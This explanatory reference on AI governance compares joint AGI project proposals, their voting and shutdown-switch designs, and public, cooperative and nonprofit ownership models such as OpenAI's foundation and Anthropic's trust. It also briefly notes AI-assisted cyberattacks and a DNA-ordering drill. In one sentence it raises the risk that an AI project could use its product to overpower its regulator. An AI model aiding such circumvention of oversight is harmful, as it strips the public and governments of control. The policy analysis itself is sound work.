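Users' safety depends on how long attackers can use a flaw before most users have installed the fix. The number of flaws that defenders fix is a poor measure, because it can rise while users become less safe. If hospitals install a fix 60 days after someone discovers a flaw and attacks begin after 20 days, attackers have 40 days. AI might shorten those times to 45 days and two days, which would give attackers 43 days even though hospitals installed the fix sooner.

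Regulators could track this gap separately for hospitals, schools and power companies, since an average would mostly reflect technology companies that update quickly. If the gap widened for half a year after open-weight models gained a new hacking skill, that would be good evidence that developers were releasing models faster than organisations were repairing their systems. A government that favours open release could commit in advance to delaying the release of more capable weights if this happened.

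That test measures harm from models that are already public, so a test before release is also necessary. Before publishing a model's weights, its developer could let independent testers remove the safeguards and use the model to attack copies of fully updated hospital and power-grid systems. If the testers could still break into most of them, the defences would not be ready.

The first clear sign that defences against a pandemic have failed could be the attack itself, so drills are the best available evidence of whether they work. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a test in which they placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Screening would have to catch nearly all such orders, and keep catching them as AI helped testers find better disguises, before it could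 justify publishing a model that makes the rest of an attacker's work easier.

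## Building advanced AI in one joint project

Releasing AI widely leaves many developers racing each other while society builds its defences. Some researchers would instead merge the leading efforts into one project that governments control. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, gives two practical reasons in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A single project could employ both the best security engineer and the best safety researcher, who today each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model. The project could also slow down when its researchers found a problem, because it would have no close rival to overtake it.

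The proposals differ mainly in who would control the project and whether anyone else could still build advanced AI.

### A national project in the United States

In the simplest version, one country runs the project alone. Supporters usually compare this to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to develop AGI. The government could buy, seize or hire the leading AI companies, then move their staff and chips to sites under military security.

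In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield considers full nationalisation unlikely. Buying the AI companies would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would meet fierce legal and political opposition. The US government could use the Defense Production Act, but that law mainly requires companies to fill government orders first.

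A national project could probably guard its secrets better than a company or an alliance, but it would also concentrate power the most. During the Manhattan Project, the Roosevelt administration hid the spending from the cabinet, the vice president and almost all of Congress. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists but had no say over the bomb and no access to it after the war. A government with AGI would also depend less on people who can refuse its orders.

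### MAGIC and the ban on everyone else

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single global laboratory. Nobody else could train AI with more than a set amount of compute. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger training runs and would stop selling advanced chips to countries that stayed out. Developers of narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could carry on as before.

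MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for a design that they could prove safe. They would build something more capable only after finding one, even if that meant waiting for a breakthrough. The first products would probably be scientific tools similar to AlphaFold, since members could share any cure the tools helped find at almost no cost.

That starting point is now out of date because anyone can download models far more capable than GPT-4. MAGIC could therefore spend years producing safer versions of what people already have. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The compute limit would have to fall as algorithms improved. A method that got the same ability out of a smaller model could also make the largest models more dangerous if it leaked. One laboratory might explore fewer ideas than many would, so they suggest a network of fewer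 than ten laboratories as an alternative, though it would be harder to secure.

The MAGIC proposal cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can agree to such a ban. But manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals. A government that gave up its own AGI programme would have to rely on its influence within MAGIC, and the proposal includes no voting rule or budget. It also doesn't address whether governments would accept the ban.

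### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva where European countries share the cost of particle accelerators that few could afford alone. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and the laboratory's scientists publish their results.

People use "CERN for AI" for quite different plans. Some want more public money for European research. Science|Business, a research news service, reported that two associations, CLAIRE and euRobotics, had asked for €100 billion over six years. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published a more detailed plan in early 2025. *Building CERN for AI* describes a laboratory for the European Union, its close neighbours and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. National representatives would decide strategy and leave daily decisions to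 the staff. The laboratory would publish its early models openly, license riskier ones to chosen companies, and keep the most dangerous ones on its own computers.

CFG's laboratory would have no exclusive rights, so it would add another competitor to the race, and a fairly small one. Its budget would be about €11 billion a year, whereas Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. CFG replies that DeepSeek got good results with relatively little money. Even if the laboratory did equally well, it would give Europe expertise and some independence without giving any developer time to pause.

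Brundage describes a merger of the leading AI efforts. Companies and countries would first develop chips and data centres that even a hostile state couldn't break into. They would then test each other's models and agree on a safety plan. They would pool their computing power and methods to build superhuman AI only after taking these steps, because thieves could otherwise steal the combined methods before anybody knew how to use them safely. He hasn't settled how to handle military uses or commercial rights.

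The comparison with CERN is weakest on secrecy. Particle physics has little military value, so CERN can employ scientists from rival countries and publish its findings. Belfield thinks the danger of espionage makes a joint American and Chinese AI laboratory neither feasible nor desirable.

### The Intelsat model

Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a global network of communications satellites. Members bought shares, voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use, and earned a return. The United States dominated at first but gradually lost influence to the others. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that this is a useful precedent because AGI, like satellites, will probably have mainly commercial uses. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence.)

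A follow-up, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns the idea into a draft treaty. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, could join only later, because having it as a founder might keep China from joining.

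The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval for any other training run above 10^27 FLOP. Countries that did not join but respected the limit would get restricted access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all trade in AI.

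The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 23 percent would be for sale to countries, companies and individuals. The last 10 percent would go to countries that keep the rules, half divided equally among them and half by population. The equal division favours very small states. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year and 190 countries qualified, Tuvalu would get about $26,000 per person and Nigeria about $7.

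Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut them all down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide the parts among the founders, so that using a model would require the consent of six of the nine. These measures are meant to stop the US government from seizing everything once AGI exists. They might only delay a seizure, because a government that controlled the buildings could try to remove the switches, and a model has to be decrypted somewhere before it can run.

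The United States would gain money, engineers and a secure supply of chips from its partners. The partners could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. Forethought says such threats seem unlikely now, but thinks governments would be more likely to make them if they expected AGI soon and feared losing all influence over it.

A project under the United Nations would represent far more people than a smaller coalition and be more likely to include China. Forethought considers it less feasible, partly because the Security Council could deadlock, as seemed possible over the Baruch Plan. Forethought tentatively prefers the smaller coalition and expects many of the details to be wrong.

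### An allied partnership run from Washington

Belfield's US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership would have similar members but would probably give them no formal votes. He considers requiring unanimity, giving each country one vote, and weighting votes by contribution, but each could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He therefore expects the United States to consult its allies and then decide. The allies could still object, or leave and take their resources with them.

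He bases the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the main contractor and allies that pay more get better access. That programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns. The AI partnership would start with one data centre and one frontier model, then expand if the trial went well. Private and national projects could later join, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership. Users in member countries would get access through a central service or through licensed organisations that held copies of the model.

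Belfield ranks the partnership above both private companies and a national project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the one on misuse depends on allies being able to restrain Washington, which may take more than a right to be consulted. Allies could threaten to build a rival project with Dutch chipmaking machines, British and Canadian researchers, and Scandinavian energy, but Belfield notes that some of them depend on the United States for their defence.

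### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under the laws of their home country, and that people and governments everywhere be able to buy shares in them. A foreign state might own up to 20 percent. It would have a say in the project and a share of the profits, which would give it less reason to race or resort to sabotage.

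Investors would need some assurance that the home government wouldn't take over the company if it became enormously valuable. Bostrom suggests adopting laws and treaties against nationalisation and placing data centres in several countries. He also expects wealthy and powerful shareholders to defend their property.

He thinks this is more practical if AGI is close, because company law and stock markets already exist and investors are already paying for AI. An organisation like Intelsat would first need a treaty and public money. Governments could add a treaty to his model later. Anthropic's share listing in November moved the industry a step towards his model.

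However, owning shares doesn't guarantee access to the product. When the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, owning shares would not have helped them. Bostrom accepts that, for this reason, rival states might still build their own AI.

The model also rewards founders and people who already have money. Bostrom responds by comparing Gini coefficients, which range from 0 if everybody owns the same amount to 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. For a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, it would be 0.96. By that measure, his model is slightly more equal than a national project. But his estimate covers shares in general, and ownership of AI companies is probably more concentrated because founders and early investors hold so much of them.

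Votes could be more unequal than profits. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary share carries one vote and a founder's share carries 1,000, so founders who held one share in every thousand would cast just over half of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes and profits to be widely spread, and suggests that governments and charities buy shares on behalf of the poor. A LessWrong commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues for drastically diluting the existing owners' stakes. Dilution would make the model fairer, but the owners would resist it, and their willingness to accept the model is one of its main advantages.

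### The proposals side by side

| | Members | Votes | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US national project** | United States | US government alone | US government |
| **MAGIC** | Any country that signs | No rule proposed | Member states |
| **European CERN for AI** | EU, close neighbours and Canada | Supermajority for strategic decisions | EU, member states and companies |
| **Intelsat-style coalition** | Nine founders, then others | By equity, with two-thirds for major decisions | Members and private investors |
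| **Allied partnership** | United States and its allies | Washington decides after consulting | Governments, companies and investors |
| **Open Global Investment** | Anyone who buys shares | By shares, in several classes | Mainly investors |

| | Does it ban rivals? | Who may halt work? | Who receives the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US national project** | Only within US reach | US government | Whoever Washington chooses |
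| **MAGIC** | Yes, above a compute limit | MAGIC itself | Member states |
| **European CERN for AI** | No | Member governments | The public at first, then licensed companies |
| **Intelsat-style coalition** | Yes, among members | Founders, with shutdown switches | Members, and others that keep the limit |
| **Allied partnership** | Not at first | Washington | Members, with the US first |
| **Open Global Investment** | Only in the one-company version | The company or its home government | Shareholders, customers and tax authorities |

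### When one state can force or block a decision

Suppose that five countries found a project. A has 52 percent of the votes, B has 18, C has 12, D has 10 and E has 8. The voting rule determines how much A can do without the others:

| What a decision needs | Whose support A needs | Who can stop A |
|---|---|---|
| **More than half of the votes** | Nobody's | Nobody |
| **Two-thirds of the votes** | B, or any two of C, D and E | B with any two of the others |
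| **Two-thirds of the votes and four of the five founders** | Any three others | Any two others |

Country A can block any proposal under all three rules. A country can block a decision if the others together hold less than the required majority, so under a two-thirds rule it needs more than a third of the votes. Counting founders as well as votes gives small countries much more influence, since D and E can stop A with only 18 percent of the votes between them.

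Forethought recommends both tests for major decisions, such as when to deploy a model. With nine founders, any four could then stop the United States. But Forethought's draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies that buy shares get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent on sale and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would rise from 52 percent to 52/77, or 67.5 percent, which would let the United States make every major decision alone.

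It also matters what happens if a vote fails. If each larger training run needs two-thirds approval, B and two smaller countries can stop the next one. If work continues until two-thirds vote to halt it, A can keep the project running even if every other member votes to stop. To leave room for caution, a project should therefore require a vote to go further. Brundage warns that a member with a secret AI programme could then vote for delay to catch up. He suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random.

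Shutdown switches can override all of these votes. In a system that Bostrom describes, several countries regularly send coded messages to the data centres, which stop if too few arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to halt the work. If the minimum were nine, any one country could halt it. Forethought doesn't specify how many founders it would take to shut down the project. If one were enough, New Zealand could shut down a project in which the United States held most of the votes.

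### How much room to pause?

If the leading American companies merged, their nearest rival would be China, which the AI Futures Project estimates is four to eight months behind. Larger training runs would extend that lead. If each doubling of compute adds roughly 3.25 months, runs three times larger would add about five months and runs ten times larger about 11. If distillation let China close half of the added gap, the total lead would be roughly 7 to 13 months. In Bostrom's scenario, the best pause between building AGI and deploying it was 9 to 16 months.

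The larger runs would also produce dangerous AI sooner. Forethought accepts this in return for being able to stop and start, but the project wouldn't have to use its lead for safety. Officials who feared China, or wanted new weapons, might keep going. The lead would also be much less useful if the project provoked rivals into racing harder.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 face a 50 percent risk of disaster if no team knows any team's capability and the highest possible capability is 1. Two hostile blocs with an enmity of 1 face the same risk under those conditions, so merging the five companies into two such blocs would not reduce it.

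Intelsat provoked the Soviet Union and other socialist countries into setting up a competing network, Intersputnik. That was harmless, but a second AGI project would restart the race. Belfield thinks including allies makes a project less threatening to China, because an American president couldn't easily persuade several governments to join a surprise attack in secret. Giving the allies real votes would reassure China more.

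### Power and theft in a single project

A company that misuses its AI today can lose customers to competitors, and a government can punish it. A government project with no competitors would escape both checks. Brundage proposes "decentralized decision-making over centralized capabilities". He compares this to electricity companies, which are often monopolies but must follow public rules about whom they supply. The comparison is only partly reassuring because an AI project, unlike an electricity company, might be able to use its product to overpower its regulator.

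Forethought would also forbid the project from building AI that is loyal to any one country or person. Members could rely on that rule only if their own experts could examine how the project trained its models. A US national project would have no foreign members to insist on such checks, so Congress, the courts and whistleblowers would have to hold it to the rule.

Merging the developers could make theft of a model less likely but more damaging. If three companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing a model to spies in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent (1 − 0.9^3). A joint project with a 20 percent chance would be twice as vulnerable as any one company, but a theft would still be less likely than with three separate companies. However, the thieves would get the combined work of the whole industry, and the project could suddenly lose its lead.

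Good security would make the project slower and harder to staff. Belfield cites RAND's five-level security scale, on which stopping a determined state takes level four or five. In 2024 no AI company had reached level three, which should stop criminal gangs. At the top two levels, staff might work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones and answer questions about their finances and private lives. Many researchers would refuse, and those who stayed would work more slowly. Recruiting from many countries makes vetting even harder, which is why Forethought starts with countries that already share secrets.

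### A joint laboratory or an inspection agency

Some supporters of an AI treaty consider a joint laboratory a distraction. They expect governments to fund only the easy version, a new laboratory that trails the companies and doesn't slow them down. The version that would improve safety requires the leading companies to stop competing and merge, which their leaders are unlikely to accept. These critics think the main problem is a lack of enforceable limits, so they want governments to agree on limits first and then create an agency to check compliance.

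Belfield proposes a joint project and an inspection agency that would oversee both the project and every organisation that received its models. The Future of Life Institute (2024) also presents a joint project and international oversight as reinforcing each other, and would let countries accumulate large amounts of compute only if they made commitments that others could verify. A joint project could make such limits easier to accept, because countries would get profits and access in return for giving up their own programmes.

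That answers the objection in principle, but governments have limited time and money. A joint project with exclusive rights can't work without chip inspection, because nobody could otherwise enforce the ban on outside training. But inspection would be useful even without a joint laboratory. Governments therefore have good reason to start with inspection, and to be wary of paying for a laboratory while every rival remains free to continue training.

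## Public, cooperative and nonprofit ownership

Giving a single AI developer a different kind of owner is easier than setting up a joint project, which requires several governments to agree or one government to take over an industry. Universities can train a public model, users can form a cooperative, and founders can put a charity or a trust in charge of their company. Supporters hope such owners would feel less pressure to race than ordinary shareholders do.

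### What each kind of owner controls

A single organisation rarely owns everything an AI system needs. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude largely on chips owned by other companies, and much of the text it trains on also belongs to others.

| Owner of | What the owner can do | What the owner usually can't do |
|---|---|---|
| **The chips** | Refuse to rent them, or cut off a customer who doesn't pay | Decide how a customer's model behaves |
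| **The model** | Copy it, change it, sell access or publish it | Serve millions of people without chips |
| **The data** | Refuse to let developers train on it, or charge them | Get it back out of a finished model |
| **The company** | Choose the people who decide what to build and release | Recall a model after publishing the weights |

Owning a company normally gives the most power over it, but a share of the profits doesn't always come with votes. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent, but neither can vote on general matters. The seven founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. Suppliers also have some power through their contracts, which cover when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner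 cautions that this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

### When a new owner would slow down

In the two-company race at the start of this reference, going fast gained company A 22, whatever B did. It also lowered B's expected payoff by 42, from 50 to 8 if B was careful and from 72 to 30 if B was fast. An ordinary shareholder in A ignores B's loss. To choose the careful pace, a new owner would have to care about a loss to B at least 22/42, or about 52 percent, as much as an equal loss to A.

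If such an owner bought A while B kept racing, the chance of disaster would fall from 40 to 20 percent, but A's expected payoff would fall from 30 to 8. A charity with a large endowment could accept that loss, but a developer that needs next year's revenue to buy next year's chips could not accept it for long. A new owner therefore reduces the pressure to race only if it has different aims and can withstand falling behind, and even then its rivals may keep racing.

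### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the Apertus model in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters. The developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, and published the weights, the training code and their methods for assembling the data. Unusually, they left out material from websites that had opted out of AI training, including material collected before the owner opted out.

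Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Apertus needed about:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, which came out two months earlier, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 80 times as much as Apertus. The Apertus run would take 4.4 million chip-hours at the practical speed of an H100. At $2.50 an hour, that is $11 million, not counting staff, data or failed experiments.

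Apertus is useful to a court or hospital that needs to know what its model learned from, and anyone can run it without a foreign company's permission. Its developers had no reason to hurry because they depend on research budgets rather than sales. But they were far behind the frontier, so their restraint didn't affect the leading companies' position or give them a reason to slow down.

### Public computing programmes

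Other governments have bought or borrowed chips for researchers who can't afford them. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, using computers, data and cloud credits contributed by government agencies and companies. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the full version, but Congress has provided far less. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre.

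California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. The AI safety law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 sets up a group to design this public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California. That part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the group's plan is due by January 1, 2027.

| | Money | Scale | Users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alps (Switzerland)** | Federal research funds | About 10,800 chips | Researchers, including the Apertus team | Opened in 2024 |
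| **Isambard-AI (UK)** | £225 million | 5,448 chips | Researchers, by application | Opened in July 2025 |
| **NAIRR (US)** | $2.6 billion recommended | Capacity on partners' computers | More than 400 research teams by 2025 | Pilot, moving to a permanent centre |
| **CalCompute (California)** | Depends on the legislature | Not decided | Mainly public-interest researchers and start-ups | Planning |
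| **Anthropic** | $70.7 billion due within a year | Up to 1 million Google chips in one 2025 deal | Paying customers and its own researchers | Growing |

Anthropic's figure comes from Zinner and covers the contractual commitments that fall due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. It works out at about $194 million a day. At that rate, the whole NAIRR budget that the task force wanted would last Anthropic 13 days, and the training run for Apertus would cost it less than an hour and a half. (The chips in the table differ in speed, so their numbers are only a rough guide.)

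These programmes are large enough for safety research on small and medium-sized models. They also let academics check companies' claims without asking the companies for access, but they don't affect how quickly frontier developers advance.

### A public alternative to commercial services

Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal propose in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that the US government build its own AI, from the data centre to the finished model, and regulate private providers as utilities. Government agencies would then have their own experts and depend less on a few contractors.

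A public service could start much smaller by running an existing open-weight model. Suppose 10 million people each use 2 million tokens a month, and running the model costs 50 cents per million tokens. The service would cost $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, which is less than Anthropic's commitments for a single day. It could help pupils with homework, explain tax forms, and keep private records away from advertisers.

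Public AI is easier to justify as a way to widen access than as a way to slow the race. Its effect on the race is uncertain and might be harmful. If people can get last year's AI free, companies can charge only for something better, so they have more reason to push the frontier forward. A public developer that tried to reach the frontier would become another competitor, probably under political pressure to show results before the next election.

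### How an AI cooperative works

A cooperative belongs to the people who use it or work for it. Each member usually has one vote, regardless of how much they have invested. Members decide how much of any surplus to keep in reserve and may share out the rest in proportion to their use of the service. If a cooperative has a surplus of $1 million, keeps 30 percent and shares out the rest, a member who accounts for 2 percent of its business receives $14,000. An investor-owned company would pay its shareholders in proportion to their shares, so the same customer might receive nothing.

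READ-COOP, a cooperative based in Innsbruck, Austria, already trains and sells AI. Its platform, Transkribus, turns old handwriting into searchable text. The cooperative has well over 200 members in about 30 countries, including archives, universities, libraries and individual historians. Members buy a share to join, and together they elect the leadership and control the platform. Users pay to process documents, and READ-COOP reinvests its surplus in the service. An archive that needs a model for one clerk's handwriting can transcribe 5,000 to 15,000 words by hand and train the model on those pages.

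The European Union funded the research project behind the technology with about €8 million, and the partners formed the cooperative in 2019 to keep the service running when the grant ended. This division of labour makes sense because a grant can pay for risky research, and members can then maintain something they already know they need.

A cooperative can also own data. Swiss researchers and doctors founded MIDATA in 2015. It stores people's health records and lets each person decide which studies may use them. Members vote on how to run it, and the surplus goes into the platform and research. Some medical AI depends on such records, so members can bargain together over their use. They have little leverage over developers of general models, who can train on other text.

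### Why members can't pay for a frontier model

The $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes over one year is a fair measure of what a frontier developer needs. To raise it from members alone, a cooperative would need:

| Members | Payment from each, every year |
|---|---|
| **1 million** | $70,700 |
| **10 million** | $7,070 |
| **100 million** | $707 |

REI, an American outdoor-equipment cooperative, has about 25 million members and charges $30 for a lifetime membership. If every member had paid that price, REI would have collected $750 million, enough to cover Anthropic's commitments for four days.

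Cooperatives can borrow or sell non-voting shares to outsiders. Anthropic has just shown that investors will put up large sums without a vote, which people often doubt. It kept about $117 billion from its November listing and a private sale held alongside it, although the outside buyers got either no general vote or one that can't outweigh the founders'. Those buyers did, however, get a full claim on future profits. A cooperative that raised $70.7 billion from investors who wanted a 15 percent annual return would have to earn $10.6 billion a year for them before its members received anything. It would then be under much the same pressure to grow that a company faces.

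A cooperative can easily afford to adapt an existing model. Training the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus on another 100 million tokens of members' documents would take about 29 H100-hours, or less than $100 of chip time. Nearly all the cost would be the time people spend choosing the documents and checking the results. This suits translators with a shared glossary, farmers with local soil records, or small hospitals that want a tool to draft discharge letters. These cooperatives would not join the AI race, and they would have little effect on the companies in it.

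### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the stock and the right to appoint and replace the company's directors.

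The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated conditions before allowing OpenAI to make the change. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. A committee of the foundation, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has unusually clear authority to stop a profitable product. It can demand stronger safeguards or halt the release of a model, even if the model otherwise meets OpenAI's rules.

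The main weakness is that nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's board when the arrangement began. OpenAI promised that within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the head of the safety committee, would not sit on the company's board. People responsible for the business could still make up most of the foundation's board, which is supposed to overrule the company.

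OpenAI had a public test of nonprofit control in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. The staff had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had full legal power to fire him, but it couldn't run the company without staff or money.

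### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of the seven board seats, and the founders' special share decides the vote for the other three. The Trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, under which the Trust could elect more of the directors over time.

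The trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors by majority vote. One seat was empty at the time of the listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

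Founder control is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's founders, however, need a majority among themselves to decide how their share is voted. Otherwise, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of the seven are in the group for 90 days. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that a 450-day transition follows, for a total of about 18 months. The board would then have three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which makes a hostile takeover harder.

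It is less clear who can change the rules that protect the Trust. The 2023 design let a large enough majority of stockholders alter the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such clause in the company's charter shortly before the listing and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Mowshowitz reads the share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust protects the mission from outside investors much better than from the people running Anthropic.

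### Who could stop a profitable release?

Suppose that Anthropic's managers want to release a model that would earn $10 billion and the trustees think it is too dangerous. The trustees can't forbid the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the share prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to persuade the four directors they elected to order management to stop, or replace them with directors who would. The model could be released before they succeeded, and they would first have to learn about the danger. Embedded evaluators could help inform them if they reported to the Trust as well as to the company.

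Courts do little to make a public benefit corporation balance its duties. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue it for failing to do so, and in a listed company they need shares worth at least $2 million, or 2 percent of the stock if that is less. At the offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A foreign government could qualify by investing, which Bostrom counts as one advantage of open share ownership. But a person whom the model might harm could not sue on this ground without buying shares. Judges also give wide discretion to directors who are informed and have no personal interest in the decision. OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on this point because state attorneys general can enforce its foundation's promises.

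Managers themselves can stop a release, and at both companies they have. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and delayed its next training run, while OpenAI paused training twice. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the founders told new investors in a letter that the company may go slower for safety even if it loses ground to competitors. The ownership structure makes such choices safer for managers who want to make them, but does much less to force them on managers who don't.

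### What the share listing changed

The listing eased some of the pressure on Anthropic but also added some. Anthropic kept $117 billion, enough to pay its commitments for about 20 months at the current rate, even if every customer left. Investors can't outvote the founders or pick a majority of the board, so they can't replace managers who slow down. Anthropic announced its six-week delay eleven days after the shares began trading.

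Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute alone, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, which is slightly less than it owes over the next 12 months. If it halted all business for six weeks, it would have about $8 billion of bills and no revenue to cover them. Delaying training would cost far less, because the chips could keep serving customers, but a long delay could lose those customers to a rival with a better model.

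Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that such contracts, along with quarterly reports to investors, create a powerful incentive against any pause. The article, written before the final figures came out, cites $518 billion, about 80 percent of which cannot be canceled. Employees add to the pressure because many own shares that they can now sell, and they would lose a lot of money if a pause halved the price. OpenAI's employees have already shown that staff can exert power over a board.

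Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's prospectus treats pacing as a matter for the whole industry and warns that the company will fall behind unless it uses AI to help build later models. This fits the two-company example, in which even an owner who prefers a careful pace loses ground by slowing down alone.

### Government stakes

In June 2026 President Trump said the government would look into owning part of the leading AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders was also interested, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI* (2026). A month later, Altman was suggesting that each leading company give the United States 5 percent of its shares, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). OpenAI had talked to officials about a fund that would hold such shares for the public, while Anthropic stayed out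 of the discussions. Trump later told *TIME* that he "might" take stakes in the two companies.

His model is the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, which came without a board seat, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts. A stake like that brings in money but gives the government no control over the company. It might even weaken regulation, because an official who blocked a release could reduce the value of the government's own holding by billions. Five percent of Anthropic would be worth $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

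A "golden share" gives its holder a veto over named decisions and need not carry any right to profits. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, which lets it block the company from moving its headquarters or closing certain plants. A golden share in an AI developer could cover training runs above a threshold or the publication of weights. If the government held one in every leading American AI company and used them all at once, none of the companies would lose ground to the others by slowing down.

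### Nationalisation

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take over the companies entirely. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says it shouldn't be left to oligarchs when other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. Governments don't let private firms own nuclear weapons, however responsible their managers seem. Public owners could also publish safety research that companies now keep from one another, and taxpayers would receive the profits.

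Nationalisation would change the race at home more than any other kind of ownership. If one government owned both companies in the earlier example, it would get a total of 100 if both were careful and 60 if both were fast, so it would have no reason to let them race. But it would have to buy all the leading developers. If it took only Anthropic, the others would keep going and could hire the staff who didn't want to work for the state.

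Buying the leading AI companies would cost trillions of dollars, as Belfield warned. Anthropic is worth roughly $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI was recently seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Together, that is more than half of what the US government collects in a year, and it doesn't include Google, Meta or xAI. The government would also need more than money to control Anthropic. If it bought every ordinary share on the market, it would hold 49.9 percent of the general vote, but the founders and the Trust would still choose the directors. It would need a law to remove them.

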